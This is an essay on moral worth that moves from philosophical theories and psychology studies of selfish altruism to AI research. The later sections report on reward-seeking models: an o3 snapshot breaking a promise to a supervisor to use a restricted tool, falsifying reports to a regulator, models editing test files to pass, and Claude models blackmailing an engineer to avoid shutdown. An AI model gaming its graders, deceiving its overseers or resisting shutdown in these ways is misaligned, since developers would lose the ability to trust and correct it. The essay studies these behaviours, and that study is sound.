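Lucy sincerely cares about keeping promises, which is to her credit. But Cunningham thinks she did right by accident, because her action reflects a hopeless misunderstanding of how much promises matter. On his account, a person's action is creditable when she does it for the reasons that make it right, in a way that manifests her knowing how to respond to such reasons. Her know-how needn't be perfect, just as someone who knows how to ride a bicycle can still fall off on rough ground. She also doesn't have to think of her action as right.

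Ron clearly fails, because he doesn't know how to respond to the fact that somebody is a person. An ordinary version of Jean passes, because she knows how to respond to a friend in difficulty. Cunningham argues that Lucy's misunderstanding is too deep for her to deserve any credit, even the little that a defender of the right-reasons thesis might give her.

Cunningham is stricter about Huckleberry Finn than Arpaly is. He denies Huck credit because, if Huck thinks that Miss Watson's property rights outweigh the fact that Jim is a person, he misunderstands what it is to be a person at least as badly as Lucy misunderstands promises. Cunningham instead gives credit to an imaginary Reflective Huck, who concludes that Jim's being a person is a decisive reason to help him, but not a *moral* reason, and that morality isn't always the most important thing. Reflective Huck is mistaken about what "moral"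 means, but he understands why he should help Jim. Many readers will agree that he deserves credit and still feel that the original Huck deserves some too.

The dog-lover raises a similar problem. Someone who would let a group of people drown to save her dog seems to misjudge how much human lives matter. If that means she doesn't know how to respond to people in danger, Cunningham has to deny her credit for the rescue. He could say that she knows how to respond to them except when her dog is involved, but then Lucy might claim to know how to respond to promises except when keeping them would make her unhappy.

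Cunningham also distinguishes know-how from reliability. Daisy hears her housemate cry out in pain and goes upstairs to help. In fact he is a masochist who is enjoying himself and needs no help. A third housemate, who thinks it would be funny to make Daisy right after all, sneaks in and shoots him with a pellet gun, so that by the time she arrives he is in pain he didn't want. If this prankster is always at home and would always do the same, Daisy's disposition to help people in pain is perfectly reliable, but she is right only because of him, much as Arpaly's grocer charged fair prices only because of the invisible hand. Cunningham holds that a person can manifest know-how only by succeeding. A pianist who makes a mess of a fugue has tried to show that she knows how to play it but has failed. When Daisy set out, she was responding to a reason that did not exist, so she wasn't yet manifesting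 any know-how, and the prank can hardly change that.

### Treating a reason as a moral reason

Singh thinks each side has half of the answer. He finds the name of Markovits's Coincident Reasons Thesis unfortunate, because a theory of credit ought to exclude coincidences between someone's motives and the moral reasons. He returns to Jack, the surgeon who drained the venom from a stranger's snake bite because he likes draining venom. Suppose Jack is instead interested in saving lives, but only in the way he was interested in venom, and sees nothing morally significant about it. This is a better interest to have, but Singh doubts that it earns Jack any more moral credit.

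In a case like Lucy's, Anna can tell a friend a painful truth or spare her feelings with a lie. She cares deeply about honesty and not at all about the friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without a thought, and on balance this happens to be right. Singh denies her credit because she ignored something that obviously mattered. He thinks people have to care enough about the overall balance of considerations to notice the weighty ones, though they don't have to weigh every one.

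On Singh's account, a right action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it for sufficient moral reasons *as such*, meaning that the reasons move her because she takes them to make the action right. Her concern for rightness guides which considerations move her and how much, rather than being a further reason alongside them. Ron and Simon are guided by a concern for rightness, but it leads them to the wrong reasons. Jack has a good reason but isn't guided by a concern for rightness.

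Jean does not qualify if she wanted to prevent embarrassment in the way that Jack wants to save lives. But Singh allows the guidance to be tacit. He suggests that Huck, whatever he says, tacitly takes Jim's being a person as a moral reason to help him, since otherwise it would be mysterious why it moved Huck. If Huck can do this while believing that he is doing wrong, Jean can surely do it too. This makes the theory much less demanding than it first appears, but also harder to test, because it is difficult to think of a kind person to whom we couldn't attribute such a tacit judgement.

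### The agent's goal

In his later paper, *The Goals of Moral Worth*, Howard tries to avoid any such extra condition. He defends the simple view that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons are sufficient moral reasons, and argues that philosophers reject this view because they have misunderstood what a reason is.

Two people may go to a baseball game because the Chicago Cubs are playing, one to see them win and the other to see them lose. Both act on the same fact, but only one is a fan. Similarly, an altruist and an egoist may both give because the gift will help the needy. The altruist wants to help them, while the egoist cares only about the pleasant tingle he gets from helping. If a reason is just a fact, they act for the same reason, and the simple view gives them equal credit. Howard therefore proposes that a reason is a pair of a fact and a goal. The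 altruist's reason combines the fact that the gift will help the needy with the goal of helping them. The egoist's combines the same fact with a different goal, and that pair is not a moral reason.

Howard has an independent argument for this, in which you must give $100 to one of two charities, one for the poor and one for equality. The gifts would do equally good work, so you may choose either, but you get a tingle from helping the poor. The fact that a gift will help them then gives you both a moral reason and a selfish one. If these were the same reason, it would outweigh the reason to give to the other charity, and you would be morally required to give to the charity that gives you the tingle. This is absurd, so Howard concludes that they are two reasons that share a fact.

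Markovits dealt with egoists by requiring that people act for non-instrumental reasons. Howard objects that giving to Oxfam purely as a means of reducing hunger is instrumental but still worthy, because the goal is good. He also prefers an account based on goals to theories that require the agent to share the principles or concepts of the correct moral theory. Peter Singer is a utilitarian and Christine Korsgaard is a Kantian, so at most one of them has the correct theory, but it would be silly to conclude that at most one of them can deserve credit for a good deed.

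The proposal deals easily with the opening cases. Jean has a good goal, to spare her friend. If Ron's goal is to avoid killing Jews in particular, the fact that Tamara is Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong. If his goal is simply to do right, Howard denies that this adds to an action's worth. In a version of the fetishism charge, he compares caring about rightness apart from what makes actions right to wanting a champion's plastic trophy without caring about being champion. That reply will not satisfy anyone who admires Schmuck Finn. Howard's appeal to goals also does not exclude Lucy or Anna, because keeping a promise and telling the truth are good goals.

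### Two versions of Jean

Sliwa doesn't say whether Jean would have killed the ex-boyfriend, so we can distinguish an ordinary Jean, who would have been horrified by the idea, from a ruthless one, who would have gone ahead. Both give the lift only to spare their friend embarrassment, without asking whether it is right.

| | Ordinary Jean | Ruthless Jean | Ron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliwa | No credit: a concern to do right did not move her | No credit, for the same reason | No credit, if his grounds are too poor for knowledge |
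| Johnson King | No credit: she was not trying to act rightly | No credit, for the same reason | Apparently credit: he tried to act rightly and succeeded |
| Isserow | Can deserve credit, if justified in believing she ought to help | Can deserve credit on the same condition | Unclear: depends on what justifies his belief |
| Cunningham | Credit: she knows how to respond to a friend's trouble | No credit: she badly misjudges how much it matters | No credit: he does not know how to respond to persons |
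| Singh | Credit, if she tacitly treats the embarrassment as a sufficient moral reason | Probably none: she ignores the balance of reasons | No credit: he acts on the wrong reason |
| Howard | Credit: her motives change when her reasons do | Credit for her goal, but her motives do not follow her reasons | No credit: his goal is not what makes sparing Tamara right |

Cunningham, Singh and Howard can therefore credit the ordinary Jean but not Ron, though Singh has to attribute a tacit judgement to Jean. Isserow could reach the same verdicts by requiring some insight into why an action is right.

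They disagree mainly about the ruthless Jean. If she deserves nothing for the lift, it is hard to see why the dog-lover deserves praise for saving the strangers, since each would let people die for something that matters much less. One difference is that the dog-lover risked her life for the people she saved, which shows that their lives mattered a great deal to her, even if her dog mattered more. Giving the lift took little effort, and shows only that Jean cared about her friend's embarrassment.

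## The volunteer with a selfish motive: how people judge good deeds

Philosophers arguing about Jean, Huck and the dog-lover often appeal to what most people would say about them, but they have usually had to guess what that is. Psychologists have asked large numbers of people about simpler cases, and some of the answers fit none of the theories.

Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, asked 162 adults about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. She works at a homeless shelter in one version and a coffee shop in the other, and he does a good job in both. Participants rated on nine-point scales how ethical and moral he was and how much they approved of his actions. His average rating was 4.75 among those who read only the shelter version and 5.62 among those who read only the coffee-shop version.

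Kantians and defenders of the right-reasons thesis would both deny the man credit for his work at the shelter, since he is there neither to help the homeless nor because he thinks he ought to be. He deserves no credit at the coffee shop either, so they would expect the two ratings to be about the same. But people seem to think less of him when his pursuit of the woman also feeds the hungry.

A third group read both versions and rated the two men almost equally, at 5.11 and 5.33. The group had only sixty people, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, philosophers usually present their cases in pairs, like the two Oxfam donors, and the odd result nearly disappears when people see both cases.

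Newman and Cain think that people who read about the shelter spontaneously compare the man with someone who volunteers there selflessly, while people who read about the coffee shop do not. They tested this on 145 people with a story about Mulberry, a shop owner who wants more customers. Participants rated him 5.70 on average when he donated millions to charity for the publicity and 6.34 when he spent the money on advertising, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other participants, who were also reminded that he could have spent the money the other way, rated him higher for the donation (6.53) than for the advertising (5.49).

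The bias can also cost charities money. Newman and Cain mention Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for good causes in nine years and collapsed after the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year. In another of their experiments, 93 people chose between a fundraiser who took a percentage and a cheaper rival who usually raised less. Those who imagined running a charity would give up about $173,000 on average before hiring the one who took a percentage, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation.

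The last experiment fits the philosophers' verdicts better. In it, 206 people rated the clothing company Gap, which had pledged half the profits from certain products to fighting disease. Pointing out that Gap kept the other half lowered its morality rating from 7.12 to 5.93, close to the 5.86 it got from people who read nothing about the pledge. The profit seems to have cancelled the credit for the donation without making Gap seem less moral than if it had given nothing, though people liked the company somewhat less.

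Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the Mulberry and fundraiser experiments with 501 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Both results held up. Participants rated Mulberry's donation 5.28 and his advertising 6.76, a much larger gap than in the original, and the reminder reversed the order again. They also found Mulberry more deceptive when he donated, although the story doesn't say he lied to anyone.

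### If the volunteer admits his motive

In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) argues that this impression of deceit explains the effect. On his theory, people reserve praise, trust and status for those who make some sacrifice to help others. They treat a good deed as a claim to these rewards, and they think badly of anyone who seems to claim more than he deserves.

Hafenbrädl first repeated the volunteer experiment with 798 Americans and got much the same result, 4.63 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop. He then added versions in which the woman interviews the man and he tells her he is only there because he wants to date her. In those versions, the ratings were 5.07 for the shelter and 5.09 for the coffee shop.

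This is roughly what we would expect from the philosophical theories. Once the man has been honest with her, the good he does at the shelter neither raises nor lowers people's opinion of him. The low rating in the original story therefore seems to reflect his pretence more than his motive. Kant's shopkeeper might get a similarly neutral rating, as long as he didn't pretend to care about children.

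In another experiment, 601 people read about a hotel owner who cares only about money. They rated him 6.53 if he cleaned up a beach for his guests and advertised it, 6.98 if he cleaned it and hardly anyone knew, and 7.15 if he renovated his kitchen and pool area instead. The difference between the last two ratings was not statistically significant.

Hafenbrädl also tested the theory with small sums of real money. Each of 1,522 people had thirty cents and could send some of it to a stranger. The amount sent was tripled, and the stranger decided how much to return, so sending money was a sign of trust. Some of the strangers had refused to give a bonus to charity until they were offered a larger one. Senders cut what they sent by 5.6 cents on average when these strangers announced their donation without mentioning the earlier refusal, but by only 2.6 cents when they admitted it. Senders cut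 4.6 cents for strangers who had refused to donate at all. Hiding a selfish motive therefore clearly reduced trust, but not significantly more than giving nothing did.

### Giving that feels good

Kant describes a philanthropist who delights in helping, and withholds esteem from him. *Selfish or Selfless?* (Barasch, Levine and colleagues, 2014) cites Kant as holding that emotion is an impure motive. In its six online studies, ordinary Americans, unlike Kant, did not appear to discount good deeds done from feeling.

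In the first study, 256 people read a form supposedly filled in by a donor to a children's charity. The more emotional the donor felt about the children, the better participants thought of the donor's character. They also expected emotional donors to get more pleasure from giving, but did not think less of them for it.

In the second study, the researchers tried to separate sympathy from distress, which psychologists have often considered selfish because a distressed person may help only to feel better. The 351 participants saw what looked like a reading from a device on the donor's skin. They rated donors with high sympathy 5.54 on a seven-point scale of moral character, and those with low sympathy 4.76. Distress raised ratings less, from 5.21 to 5.47, and its effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much sympathy people thought the donor felt. Participants apparently valued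 distress as a sign of concern for the children. In a third study, with 470 people, distress improved the rating of someone who gave a $2 bonus to charity, but made no significant difference for someone who took a gift card instead.

The sixth study compared different benefits. Its 276 participants rated Jeff, who reads about hungry families and gives to a soup kitchen. His rating was 6.04 if he expected giving to make him happy and 5.66 if he expected no effect on his mood. Expecting a tax break lowered his rating from 6.16 to 5.33, and expecting to see his name in the newspaper lowered it from 6.24 to 5.04.

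These results count against the claim that people ordinarily think pleasure spoils a good deed, but they are weaker evidence against Kant. Participants rated the donor's character on a scale that included "nice" and "good", and Kant would agree that the sympathetic man is amiable. Barasch and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they found the same pattern when they dropped the items most closely related to warmth. A more serious limitation is that none of their donors gives from duty. The unfeeling donor in the first study mentions only having read an article about hungry children, so participants may have wondered what moved him. People might have admired Kant's grieving man, who has an explicit moral motive, more than either kind of donor.

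*How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* (2026) points out that most research of this kind contrasts a wish to benefit others with a wish for personal gain. The paper separates two unselfish motives, generosity and justice, which brings it closer to Kant's contrast between sympathy and duty.

### Motives and side effects

Jeff expects to feel happy, but the story doesn't say that he gives *in order to* feel happy. Arpaly drew the same distinction in discussing Kant's philanthropist. Carlson and Zaki (2018) built it into their experiments in *Good deeds gone bad*. Participants read about people doing things like giving blood, and learned either that the person did it to get a benefit or that the benefit simply followed.

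The first study had 287 participants and the second had 406. The table gives the average ratings from the second, on a scale from −5 (extremely selfish) to +5 (extremely altruistic).

| Benefit | As the motive | As a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Material, such as a gift card | −0.96 | 2.66 |
| Social, such as impressing friends | −0.48 | 2.65 |
| Emotional, such as feeling good | 2.89 | 3.22 |
| To others, such as helping someone in need | 3.80 | 3.25 |

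People draw Arpaly's distinction to some extent. They rate someone who gives blood in order to feel good about a point lower than someone who gives to help, but they rate someone who gives to help and feels good afterwards almost as highly as if the good feeling were absent. Even the person who gives in order to feel good is rated far higher than someone who wants a gift card. Perhaps participants assumed, as they seem to have done with distress, that only a person who cares about others would get much pleasure from helping them.

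Material and social benefits lowered the ratings slightly even when they were only side effects. None of the theories implies that an unsought gift card makes giving blood less creditable, and it is hard to see how it could. Participants may have suspected that the donor had wanted the card all along. But they were not especially cynical by default, and were less suspicious than Kant. When the story included no motive or benefit, they rated the helpers at 3.27, about the same as people whose actions benefited only others.

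Another group rated people doing ordinary things, such as going to see a film, at 0.32 on average, so giving blood for a gift card seemed more selfish than going to the cinema. This resembles the result for the volunteer, but the scale makes it less surprising. Going to the cinema is hardly selfish or altruistic, so a rating near zero may mean only that the question didn't apply. Giving blood for a gift card, however, looks fairly selfish compared with other ways of giving blood.

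In *Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)*, Harrell and Traeger (2026) again found that people rate self-interested helpers as less altruistic than those who don't help at all. FORRT, an organisation that keeps a public record of replications, lists theirs as successful.

### How widely people share these reactions

This reaction is common, but many people don't have it consistently. In one of Hafenbrädl's experiments, 401 participants, mostly young people at a business school laboratory in Spain, each judged helpers with many different motives. About 76% gave helpers who wanted praise, popularity, trust or status a lower average rating than people who had just bought some novels or gone for a hike, but only 36% rated every one of those helpers lower.

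These participants saw both kinds of case and still preferred the hiker, whereas Newman and Cain's paired group saw no real difference between the two volunteers. The results are compatible because the man at the coffee shop is trying to manipulate someone and the hiker isn't. People who compare two equally selfish schemes don't seem to think the useful one is worse, but they do tend to think that seeking praise is worse than minding one's own business.

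Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans recruited online, and the rest from Spain. Hafenbrädl says that in other cultures people might not assume that a helper is claiming any reward unless the helper asks for one. If so, the volunteer might get a better rating there without having to confess.

### What the ratings can settle

None of these experiments covers a case like Huckleberry Finn's. David Faraci and David Shoemaker's *Huck vs. JoJo* (2014) is about whether moral ignorance affects praise and blame alike, as Arpaly's symmetry premise requires. If people excuse a wrongdoer because of his mistaken conscience but don't give Huck less credit for having one, the premise goes against common opinion. That would make the premise less appealing but wouldn't refute it, since Arpaly supports it with a comparison to factual mistakes. People might also give Huck extra credit because defying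 his upbringing was so hard, which would hide any credit he lost through ignorance.

The question the researchers ask also matters. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, report that people think actions beyond the call of duty deserve more praise than dutiful ones. A shopkeeper who charges a child a fair price from duty might therefore get little praise, because people expect fair prices, though Kant would still say that he deserves esteem.

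Experiments can show that a philosopher is wrong about what most people think. They can also show what influences an intuition, which is sometimes a reason to distrust it. Participants judged Mulberry's donation worse than his advertising until they read that he could have advertised instead. They could easily have worked that out for themselves, so it would be unwise to base a theory on either ranking.

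But finding the cause of an intuition doesn't always discredit it. If people think badly of the volunteer because he seems deceitful, they may be right, since he lets everyone believe that he enjoys the work. More ratings would not settle whether his deceit should affect the credit he gets for serving soup or only our opinion of him as a person, because that is a moral question. Barasch and colleagues similarly note that their results concern what people infer from a donor's feelings, not what they should infer. A Kantian could accept all their figures and still deny that the warm-hearted donor's gift has moral worth, though it would then be harder to claim that ordinary moral opinion agrees with Kant.

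## The language model that behaves well for reward

People who rated the volunteer knew his motive because they had read it in the story. Nobody can stipulate a language model's motives in this way. After developers train a model to behave as they want, they still have to ask, as Kant did of the shopkeeper, whether it behaves well for a good reason or only because good behaviour is rewarded.

Good behaviour is rewarded, in a sense, because much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a short program, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The grader may be a program that runs the code to see whether it works, or a second language model that judges the answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and attempts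 like the low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model habitually does what tends to score well. The algorithm uses only the scores, so if a conscientious attempt and a cynical one score equally well, it makes both kinds more likely.

### Produced by reward and done for reward

Reward can produce a model's behaviour without the model behaving that way for the sake of reward. A child whose parents praise her for owning up may at first do it for the praise, but grow into a woman who tells the truth even when nobody could find her out, because she thinks it wrong to mislead people. Her brother, praised in the same way, might instead learn to work out what adults want to hear. Kantians can accept this distinction between how a motive arose and what it is now, at least if Wood is right that a will can be good whatever led the person to her maxims.

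Reward can also shape a system that has no notion of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, instead of looking for the coin. It was pursuing the wrong goal, but that goal wasn't reward. Another agent, in a boat-racing game, circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It exploited a flaw in the scoring without, as far as anyone can tell, representing that it was being scored.

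Training can even spread traits that the grader ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy system that chooses from a small, fixed set of actions. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If polite answers happened to be more accurate, a grader that checked only accuracy could make a model more polite. A motive, good or bad, might spread in the same way.

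### Setting the grader against everyone else

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. They use "grader" broadly, to include anything that tests the model after training or monitors it in use. The degree of reward-seeking can vary with the setting. A model might think about graders when it writes code, which resembles its training, but not when it chats. "Beliefs" here are information the model has absorbed and acts on, and the definition doesn't require the model to be conscious.

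A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed. They couldn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models tend to suspect they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

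They therefore trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated the preference as established fact. One, a fake transcript of a company meeting, says that "Sam" sees double quotation marks in computer code as reflecting OpenAI's core values. The documents described what people or graders wanted but never showed a model complying, because the model being trained might then have copied the example.

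Teaching the model one preference at a time did not work. If it learns that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like that style too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers removed this ambiguity by teaching two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learned the reverse. They measured reward-seeking by how much more often the first copy used style A than the second. They made the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an invented European law as a control. Most of the preferences concerned trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model has no independent reason to prefer either option.

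The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which sided slightly more with the grader. The researchers suspect that training had not changed this version enough to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

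### The promise to the supervisor

The main experiments used four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across fourteen sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader on questions of style. The rise was clear on some tasks, but smaller and less certain on others. Results changed much less across snapshots when the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another. This suggests that the later snapshots were not just better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected every pairing.

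The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming job. A supervisor will grant it access only if it promises never to use that tool, so it must either leave the job unfinished or break its promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

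The table gives the results for the earliest and latest snapshots, below the patterns we would expect from models with simpler motives.

| | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Model guided by the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Model guided by leadership | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| Model guided by honesty | Keeps it | Keeps it |
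| Early o3 snapshot | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
| Late o3 snapshot | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

The late snapshot comes close to the first pattern. In one transcript it recalls that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, and considers admitting that it can't finish the job. It then predicts that the grader will run tests and mark this as a fail, so it decides to make the promise and use the tool anyway. A model's stated reasoning may not reveal its motive, so the researchers rely mainly on changes in behaviour. A second task, where the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result, with a small gap for the early snapshot and a large one for the late one.

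Before it had read any of the documents, the late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate in the table. Convincing it that honesty would score well got it to keep its word about nine times in ten. The experiment therefore improved a dishonest model's behavior rather than corrupting an honest model.

Training that teaches a model to cheat also seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one point of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, appears to have learned something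 more general than how to edit them.

The o3 results come from a single training run and from snapshots without safety training, so we can't infer from them how the released o3 would have behaved. Most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to assume that the documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change. They didn't test every authority a model might follow, and they say OpenAI's published specification for its models might matter more than the grader.

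Other models may behave differently. In December, the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, which may mean that Olmo's training never made it a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their own documents work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that the documents failed.

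The test also does not separate final from instrumental reward-seeking. A final reward-seeker wants reward or approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants approval as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Both follow the grader as long as its verdict matters to them, so both would produce the first pattern in the table. They might behave very differently once no grader could affect anything they cared about. The instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to keep pleasing anyone, while in an extreme case the final one might try to take control of the scoring.

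### How far the model resembles the shopkeeper

Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seekers as showing "right behavior for wrong reason", and Kant thought the same of his shopkeeper. In both cases the motive happens to favour good conduct, and as long as it does, observers can't infer the motive from the conduct. Improving the grader would not change the motive. A perfect grader would only keep the conduct good, as the invisible hand kept the prices of Arpaly's grocer fair. Training on more kinds of task may not help either, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward on those too.

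Kant had to stipulate that the shopkeeper didn't love his customers, but the researchers can give two copies of one model opposite beliefs about what is rewarded and compare what they do. The comparison concerns what the model would do in other circumstances, which Isserow would think relevant, as with the bystander's remark about the audience at the rapids. The 87% matters because it suggests why the other copies kept their promise.

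The comparison with the shopkeeper is less helpful about what counts as right. His prices are morally right, but for Højmark and colleagues the right behaviour is whatever the users or developers intend. A model guided by leadership would keep its promise when it believes leadership wants honesty and break it when it believes leadership wants the task finished. Developers may well prefer such a model, but its motive is no closer to honesty than the reward-seeker's. It resembles Sliwa's bureaucrat, who thinks doing right means following his superior's orders. Only a model that kept its promise in both cases would seem to care about the promise, and even then some untested authority might have told it to.

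It is also less clear that the model is selfish. The shopkeeper's profit is good for him because he can spend it, but a high score is not obviously good for a model, and perhaps nothing could be. A model that seeks reward for its own sake might be less like a greedy man than like someone who wants a trophy but has no interest in the sport. A model that seeks reward as a means to something else might have a decent aim. Suppose a model cared about honesty and expected a bad grader to train this concern out of it. It might give whatever answers the grader rewarded in order to stay honest afterwards. That would be a dangerous habit in a system that people are trying to correct, and the model could be wrong about its own values, but its motive would not be self-interest as Kant understood it.

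Reward also works differently from profit. Profits influence the shopkeeper only if he notices them, whereas reward changes a model during training whether or not the model represents it. The shopkeeper's profits also continue for as long as he trades, but there is often no score to win once a model is in use. A reward-seeker may then be acting on a mistaken belief that something is grading it, or have nothing to guide it. Højmark and colleagues think reward-seekers are most likely to let their developers down in this situation.

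### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward can strengthen many different motives, we need some reason to expect reward-seeking in particular. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. There is a simple argument that variety in the training tasks could be one such pressure, and that it could favour reward-seeking.

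Suppose a model trains on a thousand kinds of task. Checking that the dates in a spreadsheet are in the right format will raise its score on a few of them, and only those will strengthen the habit. Asking what the grader is likely to check could raise its score on nearly all of them, so nearly every round of training could strengthen that habit. If the model trained only on spreadsheets, it would be much more likely to end up with the habit of checking dates instead.

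This is a problem for developers because they usually try to correct a model that has learned the wrong thing by varying its training tasks. If the designers of the coin game had put the coin in different places, running to the right would have stopped working, and the agent might have learned to look for the coin. But every reinforcement learning task has a grader, so a model that attends to the grader can still earn reward when the tasks vary.

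The argument is not conclusive, because seeking reward is not the only strategy that works nearly everywhere. Careful arithmetic and trying to do what the user asked are also useful in many tasks. Where the grader rewards exactly what the user wanted, a model that cares about the user can score as well as one that cares about the score. The reward-seeker has a clear advantage only where the grader rewards something else, as when a program can pass the tests without working properly. Thinking about the grader might also help a model discover good methods sooner, but it could equally be a distraction.

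Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It also mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may take a shortcut they would normally forbid. Taking the shortcut is then no longer disobedient, so a model that wants to do as the developers ask is at less of a disadvantage.

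### Training with reasons

When developers find a model misbehaving, they usually train it not to. Højmark and colleagues worry that this may only teach a reward-seeker what the grader rewards in such cases, much as an inspector's visit might teach the shopkeeper which prices inspectors check. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have studied whether training a model on the reasons for good behaviour works better.

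Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to correct this directly, by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to act unethically in a similar dilemma. Misbehaviour on the three kinds of dilemma they used as a test fell only from 22% to 15%.

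They then produced new examples in which the system again declined, but was more likely to discuss its values and explain why the unethical option was wrong. They gave the model that wrote these examples extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. Training on the new examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The two sets of examples are rather like the philosophers' pairs of cases, since the system does the right thing in both, but the second set gives more of the reasons for doing it.

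In a third set of examples, users described their own ethical problems and the model gave them thoughtful advice, so the AI system itself faced no dilemma. Training on this set worked as well as training on a set of dilemmas about twenty-eight times as large, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which a model revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. Training on cases like the test can produce good scores that don't carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

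The principles come from what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas its predecessor listed principles, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, on the grounds that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well and the narrator describes their thoughts. In their best result, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

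These results show that examples with reasons can improve a model's behaviour more than examples without them, but not that the model then acts for those reasons. The researchers use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a model gives the user, and a model could learn to explain itself well and behave well without its explanations guiding its behaviour. It may also have learned to play a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the role. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they believe themselves, so they may have learned what Claude values without fully adopting those values.

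A reward-seeker might also write a lot of ethical reflection if it had worked out that graders reward it. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. But training on advice to users changed what the model did in its own dilemmas, which counts against the simplest suspicion, that it had only memorised which answers score well in one kind of test. Researchers could test this further with the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They could convince a model trained on reasons that its grader now penalises moral scruples, and see whether it still refuses to blackmail the engineer. If it did, it would probably not be refusing for reward, though it might still be refusing because Anthropic wants it to.

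## The language model that gives the right moral answer

A man asks a language model whether he may tell his wife he is working late when he is really arranging her surprise party. The model answers yes, which is presumably correct. But we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model gave it because the lie will soon come out and she will be glad of it, because people who write about surprise parties nearly always approve of them, or because the man obviously hoped to hear it.

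*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them "based on morally relevant considerations". Some researchers had credited models with moral expertise because many people prefer the models' ethical reasoning to that of humans. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the co-authors, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that this presumes a capacity for which there are no tests. He doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but allows that future ones might.

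This definition resembles the right-reasons thesis, since both require the right result to come from the relevant considerations. But competence is a general ability, while moral worth belongs to single actions. Huckleberry Finn would have given the wrong answer if asked whether to turn Jim in, but he may still deserve credit for protecting him.

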